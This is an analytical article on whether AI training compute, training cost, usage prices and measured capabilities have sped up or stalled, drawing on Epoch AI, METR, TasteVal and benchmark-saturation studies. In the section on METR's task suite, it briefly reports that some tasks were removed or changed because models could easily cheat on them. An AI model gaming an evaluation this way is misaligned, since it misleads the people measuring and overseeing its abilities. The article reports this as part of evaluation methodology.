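The bigger problem is missing data. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was still on trend, since compute grew 4.3× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. At 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3, the largest run should have reached between 2 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP by November 2026, or roughly 5 to 20 times Grok 4's compute.

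No known run is that large. Under a rule that counts twelve months without a new largest known run as a stall, the public record has stalled. But the leading models of 2026 are closed, and their developers haven't published their training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026. Either could have used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, or less compute than Grok 4, and the list of known runs would be the same.

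We can't fill the gap by assuming that a better model used more compute. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A list of record-setting training runs would therefore omit GPT-5, although it led the capabilities index at its release. If other developers made similar choices, the largest runs could stop growing for a while even without a shortage of chips or money, because companies had found better uses for their chips.

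Chip sales are easier to follow because manufacturers report their revenue. There are signs that sales growth has slowed further since it dropped from 6× to 2.5× a year, but Epoch AI says these signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its Rubin chips but recorded no sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

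The measured growth rate also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year when measured by the arithmetic chips can do, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6×.

Slower growth in chip sales doesn't immediately slow the growth of the largest training runs, because a company can give one run a larger share of its chips or let it run for longer, though both have limits. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for frontier training grew about 2.4× a year, while the total stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.3×. The rest of the growth in training compute had to come from other sources, including longer runs. Once runs can't get any longer, training compute can outgrow the chip supply only by taking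 chips from other uses. Epoch AI has since argued that the overall construction of computing capacity would have to speed up for scaling to continue.

Data center capacity also gives a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one-third utilization, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. That is eight times Grok 4's training compute and within the range that the trend implies for late 2026. So there is enough hardware for a training run as large as the trend implies, but we can't tell from outside whether anyone has done one.

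## Has the growth of training cost changed pace?

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the cost of training the largest AI models: 2.4× a year in a 2024 analysis and 3.5× a year on its current dashboard. On a log scale, the second trend is 1.4 times as steep, which could mean that spending has accelerated. But developers rarely publish training costs, so both rates are based on estimates for a selection of models.

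### Estimating a cost that nobody publishes

Estimates of training cost usually start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the run lasted. When the developer hasn't disclosed them, an analyst can divide the training compute by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour. Any error in the compute estimate then carries over to the cost estimate.

The simplest way to turn chip-hours into dollars is to multiply them by a cloud company's rental price. A developer that owns its chips usually pays less than that, so the other approach is to spread the hardware's cost over its working life, count the share used by the run, and add the cost of energy.

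Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it costs $48 million. If the developer instead bought the chips for $30,000 each and writes them off evenly over four years, the run uses up about 7% of a $300 million purchase. Adding 23% for networking brings this to $25 million before energy. The purchase price, the rental bill and the written-off cost could each reasonably be called the cost of the run, so a comparison over time has to use the same measure throughout. The growth rate will be right even if the method overstates every cost, as long as it always does so by the same factor.

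### From 2.4× to 3.5× a year

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) applied both methods to models released from 2016 onward that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. Estimated costs grew 2.4× a year (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×) using hardware write-offs plus energy, and 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.1× to 3.1×) using rental prices. The agreement suggests that the choice of price doesn't matter much, but it doesn't check the chip-hours, because both methods use the same ones.

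These figures cover only the final training run. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few other models, the researchers also estimated the cost of development, including staff and experiments. Epoch AI reported that hardware made up 47–67% of that cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

Cottier and Rahman (2024) published the 2.4× rate in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, which is still on Epoch AI's website. (The title is slightly off, since 2.4× a year is a doubling every nine and a half months.) The dashboard with the 3.5× figure gives no method, sample or interval for it. However, the page with the 2.4× rate lists estimated costs for 59 models up to Grok 4, enough to test how much the choice of models can affect the result.

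| Models compared | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|
| All 59 models, 2016 to 2025 | 2.7× |
| The 38 models released since 2020 | 4.6× |
| The 33 language models released since 2020 | 4.0× |
| From GPT-3 ($2 million) to Grok 4 ($500 million) | 2.9× |
| From OpenAI Five ($4 million) to Grok 4 | 2.4× |

The first three rows are straight-line fits to the logarithm of cost, and the last two each compare only a first and last model. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had the most expensive training run on the list when it came out in December 2019.

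So the same list supports rates on either side of 3.5×, and a sample of recent language models gives a rate well above 2.4× without any change in method. The fits since 2020 are steep partly because costs rose faster among the cheaper models on the list. The cheapest cost about $4,000 in 2020 and 2021, and $3 million in 2024. The cost of the most expensive runs grew much more slowly, and that growth depends heavily on Grok 4. Without it, the record cost rises by only 1.7× a year from OpenAI Five to Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

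There is some evidence of a real change in these data. Separate lines before and after the start of 2020 fit better than a single line, with an F of 5.3. That is above the 5% threshold of about 3.2 for a date fixed beforehand, but below the threshold of about 5.9 for a date found by searching the data. The second line also starts at just over a quarter of the level where the first ends, which suggests a change in the mix of models, as with the drop in the compute data at the end of 2017.

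Some individual estimates also look odd. Google's FLAN appears to have used about 20 times as much compute per dollar as GPT-3.5 did a year later, probably because its listed cost covers only the further training of an existing model.

Because the data are so scattered, even a real shift from 2.4× to 3.5× would take years to confirm. The list's language models released since 2020 typically lie a factor of 3.6 from their trend line, and there are only about six of them a year. Under the earlier formula for the time to detect a slope change, the difference between the two rates would take about four and a half years to reach twice its standard error, even if the analyst already knew the old rate.

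Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 4 doesn't settle whether growth has sped up either. If costs had grown 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a run at the time of Grok 4 would have cost about $300 million. At 3.5× a year, it would have cost $730 million. The estimate for Grok 4 is $500 million, between the two. It is fairly safe to say that the largest training runs have more than doubled in cost each year since GPT-3, but not that this growth has sped up.

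Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Starting from Grok 4's cost, either growth rate would pass a billion dollars during 2026, but Grok 4 is the only model on the list from after August 2024. A stall in training costs since mid-2025 would be as hard to detect as a stall in training compute.

### How chip prices can put a break into cost

Cost, compute and chip prices are linked by a simple equation:

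training cost = training compute / compute per dollar,

so the growth factor of cost is the growth factor of compute divided by that of compute per dollar. With compute growing 5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49×, cost should grow 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4× a year. On the log scale the slopes subtract, 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53 orders of magnitude a year. About three quarters of the growth in compute therefore comes from spending more, which fits the statement in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* that most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending.

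The result is so close to the dashboard's 3.5× that Epoch AI may have calculated its figure similarly. But the result is imprecise. The growth of compute has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, and Epoch AI gives 1.36× to 1.66× for chip performance per dollar. If the two errors are independent, cost growth could be from 2.7× to 4.2×, which overlaps the interval from 2024. The division also combines data from different periods, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip series covers only 2023 to 2025.

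The 1.49× also averages the flat stretch and the jump described earlier, with growth of 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly a doubling each year after that. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20% in the fourth, and 79% a year later. If either compute or spending had grown at a constant rate throughout, the other would have changed pace.

| Growth per year | 2023 to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to end of 2025 |
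|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.06× | about 2× |
| Cost, if compute grows steadily at 5× | 4.7× | 2.5× |
| Compute, if cost grows steadily at 3.4× | 3.6× | 6.8× |

In the second row, the slope of the cost trend falls by about 40% even though developers keep scaling up their training runs at the same rate. A break test on cost alone could detect this slowdown, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a loss of confidence in larger models. In the third row, compute accelerates even though budgets don't.

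Real training costs wouldn't change pace this sharply, because the series tracks chips when companies buy them, and a run in 2025 may use chips from 2023. Chips are also only about half the cost of a run, so the equation is approximate unless servers, networking and energy get cheaper per operation at the same rate. Epoch AI has another series that uses the release price of a whole eight-chip server, which includes some of these other costs.

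Accounting choices can also create apparent breaks in the cost trend. Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips for as long as they are sold, so it misses later discounts. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at the market price, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. In the cost estimates, Google's Gemini Ultra got about three times as much compute per dollar as GPT-4, although it came out only nine months later. Training more of the largest models on Google's chips would flatten the estimated cost trend even if nothing had become cheaper to make.

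### Company spending and the price of use

A single training run accounts for a small part of what a large developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending would pay for about 20 runs at Grok 4's estimated cost. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. These totals presumably include experiments and the compute used to serve customers, so they can keep growing even if the largest run doesn't.

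The price of using a finished model is separate from the cost of training it, and its trend depends on whether the analyst tracks a fixed level of performance or the best models available. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year, while the price of running the best models rose by 3× to 18× a year because those models were larger and did more reasoning.

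Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the falling price. They limited the effect of changing competition by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about 3× a year from more efficient algorithms.

How fast the price falls also depends on the chosen score. Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year across different performance levels on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by 40× a year. The fastest declines were all recent, so Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last.

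### A stall that depends on the window

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that covers the whole market instead of one score at a time. It uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026, and a capability estimate for each model from 64 benchmarks. The index comes from a regression,

log price = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error,

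in which the δ's show how prices changed for models of equal capability. Zhu fits this to a window of several months, moves the window forward one month, fits it again, and joins the monthly changes into an index.

From January 2025 to August 2026, models' list prices fell by only 9% a year, because better models tend to launch at the old prices. The index that adjusts for capability fell by 52% a year.

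Those prices are per token, the small unit of text that providers charge for. A reasoning model uses many more tokens to finish a task, so Zhu also calculated a price per task by multiplying the token price by the number of tokens each model needs. The result for price per task depended on the length of the window.

| Window | Index runs from | Monthly changes | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
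| 7 months | September 2025 to August 2026 | 11 | Rises 63% a year |
| 13 months | March 2026 to August 2026 | 5 | Falls 60% a year |

An analyst could use the first row to report that prices have stopped falling, or the second to report that they are falling rapidly. Zhu chose the 7-month window by a rule stated beforehand, which required at least 12 index points shared with the per-token series. The rule is good protection against picking a preferred answer, but the 7-month result is still imprecise because the series is short. Its interval runs from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise.

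The rows differ in the dates they cover as well as in window length. The index can't begin until the first window is full, so the longer window leaves out the six months from September to March. If the price per task rose during those months and fell afterwards, both rows could be roughly right. Comparing the two windows over the same five months would show how much of the disagreement comes from the dates.

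In the September 2026 version of the paper, Zhu set aside the 13-month result because five monthly changes were too few, and didn't treat a rise in the price per task as established either. Zhu's firmer claim was that this price had fallen more slowly than the price per token, if it had fallen at all. Even that is uncertain, because two of Zhu's three intervals for the difference between the two rates include zero and the third barely excludes it.

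The fall in the price per token is more reliable. It appears with windows of 7, 13 and 25 months, at 34% to 53% a year, whether or not the regression adjusts for differences between providers. Its size is less certain because it depends on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated decline shrank from 52% to 21% a year.

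## Did AI capabilities speed up in 2024, and again since?

Several analyses have found that AI capabilities grew faster after 2024 than in the two years before. They differ on when the change happened and how large it was, and there is even less agreement on whether a second speedup has followed.

### The April 2024 break

Ho and colleagues ran their detector on the real data and found a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Even a ratio above 2 would have been weak evidence of an acceleration, because the detector has a false-alarm rate of 38%.

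Their equation linking capability C to METR's time horizon makes these units easier to interpret:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The horizon doubles every 6.4 months at 0.352 units a year and every 3.3 months at 0.689. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a possible speedup in METR's own data, from a doubling every 7 months to one every 4, a ratio of 1.75. The two speedups are similar partly because Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to METR's horizons.

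Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the ECI. It tried 5,000 possible break dates on the 17 record-setting models, fitting two lines that met at the break. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The difference in BIC implies odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favor of the break. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, two lines had a better BIC than a single line about 80% of the time. The ECI uses the same method and the same collection of benchmark results as Ho and colleagues, so this isn't an independent confirmation. Epoch AI also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

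The ECI result also depends on requiring the two lines to meet. As shown earlier, separate lines of at least five data points each fit better, and they show a pause after GPT-4 with almost the same growth rate before and after it. The choice between the two descriptions depends largely on the four record-setting models before GPT-4, whose scores have intervals 18 to 33 points wide.

### Three start dates, three doubling times

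In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods, on both its old and new task suites.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The 197-day figure uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR didn't retest.)

If the horizon had grown at one steady rate, all three start dates would give the same doubling time, apart from noise. Quoting the 89-day figure as the current pace in effect assumes a break at the start of 2024, without testing whether a break fits better than a straight line or allowing for the freedom to pick another year. Because the periods overlap, the 197-day trend includes the fast growth since 2024, so dividing 197 by 89 doesn't give the ratio of the slopes before and after a break.

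A small change in the start date can greatly change the estimated doubling time. On the new suite, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the version from that November has one of 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 151 days measured from the first GPT-4, but every 116 days measured from the second, because that leaves out eight months with almost no progress.

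Even those eight flat months depend on which task suite is used. On the old suite, the two versions of GPT-4 scored 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, an increase of 57%. The new suite lowered both estimates and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For models since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one. These intervals overlap, so the two suites don't clearly disagree.

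The main advantage of METR's series is that it starts before GPT-4's long lead. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-2 in November 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Recovery from a pause therefore can't explain the whole speed-up in this series, although the series includes very few early models.

Part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from measuring capability by task length. Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is unusually easy for AI, and frontier models did so between GPT-4 and the end of 2024. But growth stayed fast afterward. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. It doubled every 113 days, nearly twice as fast as in METR's original trend, where it doubled every seven months.

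Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in each task's estimated length. This changed the horizons considerably, but the doubling times by less than 10%. METR may have assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, a bias that the analysis couldn't rule out and that might change the trend.

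### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI carried out a broader comparison using four measures:

- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the new suite;
- a mathematics index that combines results from several benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, on which models write code for machine-learning problems.

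Epoch AI prepared each of these in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record at release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gave the best available score for every day, and the fourth filled in the days between records with a straight line. The fourth guards against progress looking faster only because companies release models more often.

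Agreement between the four versions is still weaker evidence than it seems, because the hundreds of points in the daily series are all derived from the same small set of models.

The eight candidate curves were one straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one corner, and five smooth curves ranging from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves to bend only upward, so only the curves made of separate segments could have shown a slowdown.

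Epoch AI judged the curves by their errors in forecasting up to six months ahead, using the expanding-window method described earlier. It found strong evidence that growth on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall on these three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their trend was roughly two to three times as steep.

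On each measure, however, several of the upward-bending curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The comparison is much better evidence against one straight line than for any particular alternative. The ECI tests also begin in June 2024, before any reasoning models existed, and the comparison doesn't explain how the curve with two lines could forecast from that date.

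In the original time-horizon paper, METR tested a hyperbola on its data for models up to March 2025, but steady exponential growth fit much better. The evidence for a faster trend in the time horizon therefore comes largely from later models.

WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fit it best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The index may also have too little early data to reveal a real break.

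If the explanation is right, it limits what the other three measures can show. They focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The ECI and the mathematics index also overlap, because both include FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

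### Why does the break come before reasoning models?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, just after that interval ends and five months after the estimated break. The break therefore seems too early for reasoning models to have caused the acceleration.

The most likely explanation is that the fit dated the speed-up too early. As explained earlier, this happens when scores jump upward and the fit requires the two trend lines to meet. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of only 3 points would move their crossing point five months earlier. The first reasoning models scored about 4 points above the previous record.

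Refitting the scores in Epoch AI's table with the break at o1-preview's release gives the following results.

| Shape | Slopes, points a year | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope | 9.1 | 49.1 |
| Quadratic curve | Rising steadily | 48.7 |
| Corner at the best date, April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 47.0 |
| Jump and new slope in September 2024 | 8.3, then 14.4 | 46.6 |
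| Corner in September 2024 | 9.1, then 16.7 | 46.5 |

The last three shapes fit about equally well, so the index gives little reason to prefer April to September. The BIC for the September fits doesn't include a penalty for searching for the date, so an analyst who chose September after looking at the chart should add 2.8. The quadratic fits nearly as well, so a gradual acceleration is also possible.

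The models released between April and September also support the later date. If we extend the slower line past April, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall slightly below it. Gemini 1.5 Pro is about 2 points above it, but a September version of that model has a similar score in the later edition of the ECI. Non-reasoning models then stayed close to the slower line for some time. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.2, and the line predicts 136.7. The reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.3, about 7 points above the line. The ECI therefore shows little sign of a speed-up before reasoning models arrived.

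METR's time horizons are harder to explain this way. On the old suite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024, about twice the time horizon of any earlier model. Its October version reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. Performance on METR's programming tasks had therefore improved for some other reason before September.

Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic checks before they trained models to reason at length. Better training data for software work could have had a similar effect. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for several changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so a break in the trend can't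 show how much each contributed.

The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models may also overstate how much reasoning alone contributed. Once reasoning models led the field, developers had less reason to put their best work into other models, which could explain some of the slower growth in non-reasoning models since then.

### Has there been another break since?

Epoch AI's straight-line trend since September 2024 rises 14 points a year for the frontier and 6 for non-reasoning models. The frontier rate is lower than the 15.5 points a year in Epoch's earlier analysis, but the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. The earlier fit had to join the slower line, and without that requirement the same scores gave 14.4 points a year.

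The straight trend over two years makes a large second speed-up among public models unlikely. But METR estimated that progress in Anthropic's models had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. If the public frontier had sped up by as much, it would have been about 13 points above the old trend line by November 2026, a level the old line would have reached nearly a year later.

The two findings can both be right because they cover different models. METR's figure is for one company, which may have been catching up with competitors or pulling ahead of them. The figure also includes three unreleased models whose training, according to The Indian Express, ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models.

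According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the 1.9 figure uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The index METR used, Anthropic's version of the ECI, also consists of tasks that are easy to check.

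The time horizon couldn't have settled the question for most of 2026, because the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In August it still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. After METR added longer tasks in November, Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

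#### TasteVal's break in December 2025

The clearest published sign of a second break comes from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design. In each of its eight tasks, the model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another model, the same one in every test, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Human experts worked under the same limits.

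A model that needs half as much chip time as the best expert has a compute multiplier of 2. This multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5. It doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterward, or 4.7 times as fast. The 14.0-month estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 54 months.

The fit uses 17 frontier models, six from before the break and eleven from GPT-5.2 onward. The first six cover about two and a half years:

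| Model | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| o3 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 |

TasteVal shows no sign of the 2024 speed-up, but couldn't have detected it. Its search for a break required at least three models on each side, so the earliest date it could test was the release of o3 in April 2025.

Part of the change in December was a jump. GPT-5.2's multiplier was 0.28, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 17 days earlier. GPT-5.4, released later, scored 0.21. But a fit that joined the two lines, and so allowed no jump, still showed faster growth, with an even shorter doubling time of 2.5 months.

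The speed-up seems to be mostly specific to experiment design. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it. Combined with the doubling times of 14.0 and 3.0 months, this implies that the same models' ECI scores rose by about 13 points a year before the break and 18 after it. General capability growth would then have sped up by a factor of about 1.4, far less than the 4.7 for experiment design. Both annual ECI rates are rough because they combine separate fits to few models.

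The result also depends on how success is measured. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts using less than half their chip time, but its final score was only 14% better. Recent models have improved much more in how quickly they find a good solution than in the quality of their best solution.

All the tasks give quick, reliable scores, which real research often doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks without showing them how their work would be scored, and both models' multipliers fell by roughly half. Since the older and newer models lost about the same proportion, this test gives no evidence that progress is slower without clear feedback, although two models are too few to measure a trend.

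Data from actual work have so far shown slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at tasks that AI did inside OpenAI and found that the length of task it completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only five months at one company, and employees may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, any acceleration on benchmarks over those months had not yet clearly appeared in this work.

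## Can the measure itself create a break or a stall?

Every capability series depends on its tests as well as on the models. Once models can answer the hardest questions on a test, their scores level off even if the models keep improving, and a change in the mix of tests can make steady progress look as if it is speeding up.

### Benchmarks that run out of questions

Suppose the best models gain 14 ECI points a year and scores follow the S-shaped curve described earlier, with a slope α of 0.15 on every benchmark.

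| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best model | 115 | 129 | 143 | 157 |
| Old benchmark, difficulty 115 | 50% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| The same, with 8% faulty questions | 46% | 82% | 91% | 92% |
| Newer benchmark, difficulty 135 | 5% | 29% | 77% | 96% |
| Newest benchmark, difficulty 155 | 0% | 2% | 14% | 57% |

An analyst who followed only the old benchmark would report a stall in the third year, while the newest benchmark alone would suggest a sudden take-off. The index rises in a straight line throughout because at least one benchmark is always in the middle of its range.

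Faulty questions make the score level off sooner. Ho and colleagues note that errors limit the highest achievable score, but their equation sets the limit at 100%. A model that correctly answers every sound question on the faulty version scores 92%. The equation converts that score to a capability 16 points above the benchmark's difficulty, no matter how much higher the model's true capability is.

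*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines saturation by the spread of scores among models released around the same time. When the spread approaches zero, the benchmark no longer separates those models. On the old benchmark in the table, the scores of two models five ECI points apart differ by 18 percentage points if the weaker model's ECI is 115, but by only 0.1 if it is 157.

Krakauer also fitted S-curves to the record scores on five benchmarks. The estimated ceiling was 94% for the general-knowledge test MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For the programming test HumanEval it was 104%, which is impossible and shows how rough these estimates are. Each fit used only seven to ten record scores, and for MMLU the S-curve fit barely better than a straight line.

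The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went through nearly the whole S-curve in about 14 months. It rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was tested, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the benchmark saturated. Scores can hardly rise further, even if models keep getting better at mathematics.

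If the index rose 14 points a year over those months, the increase would imply a slope α of about 0.4, twice that of ARC-AGI. The slope may be steeper because Tier 4 covers an unusually narrow range of difficulty, or because models improved faster in mathematics than overall. The two scores also come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the June version, which corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and has 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50.

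A correction like this can create a break by itself. If a fifth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a model solves 75% of the problems with correct keys, it scores 60% before the correction and 75% after. With a slope of 0.15, the difference looks like 4.6 ECI points, or four months of progress. Analysts have to rescore the older models on the corrected version to avoid this.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, has a different fault, which is that some of its tests reject correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found this fault in at least 59.4% of them. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading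 models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so scores above 84% could partly reflect memorization.

### When the set of tests keeps changing

As benchmarks saturate, researchers replace them, creating what Krakauer calls a "moving battery" of tests. The later scores in a long series therefore come from different tests than the early ones. The ECI can link these scores only if a single underlying ability explains most of the differences between models.

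Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models have begun to specialize, which would make any single index depend more on its choice of tests.

But the 64% comes from only four models. Saturation could also produce the drop, because once scores bunch near the ceiling, noise makes up more of the remaining variation. When Krakauer added models to a single pool in order of release, the share stayed above 90%.

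A CUSUM test on the shares from this growing pool found a significant change in early 2024 (p = 0.004). Krakauer warns that the values aren't an ordinary time series, since each value shares all but one of its models with the next. The test also shuffles the order of the models, so it can't separate a gradual trend from a sudden change.

### The upper limit of METR's tasks

The time horizon has no 100% ceiling, but METR can estimate it well only where it has enough tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a researcher on the original paper explained that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

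The original suite was also short of mid-length tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, it had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the progress of 2025 took place. In January 2026, METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. It also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. Weeks later, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report.

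With few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose a model completes 73% of four-hour tasks and there is little data on anything longer. The curve falls to 50% at 11 hours if its steepness, β, is 1 (using natural logarithms), but at 21 hours if β is 0.6.

In March 2026, METR found that its software had been making the curves slightly too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier language models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or more than a month of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. That hardly changes the growth rate over several years, but it matters when comparing the newest models.

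The shape of the fitted curve can make a better model look worse. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

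| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell 40%, almost entirely because the model had done so well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

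The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain. A task can end up among the longest because the people who timed it were slow or because a researcher guessed too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. This had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

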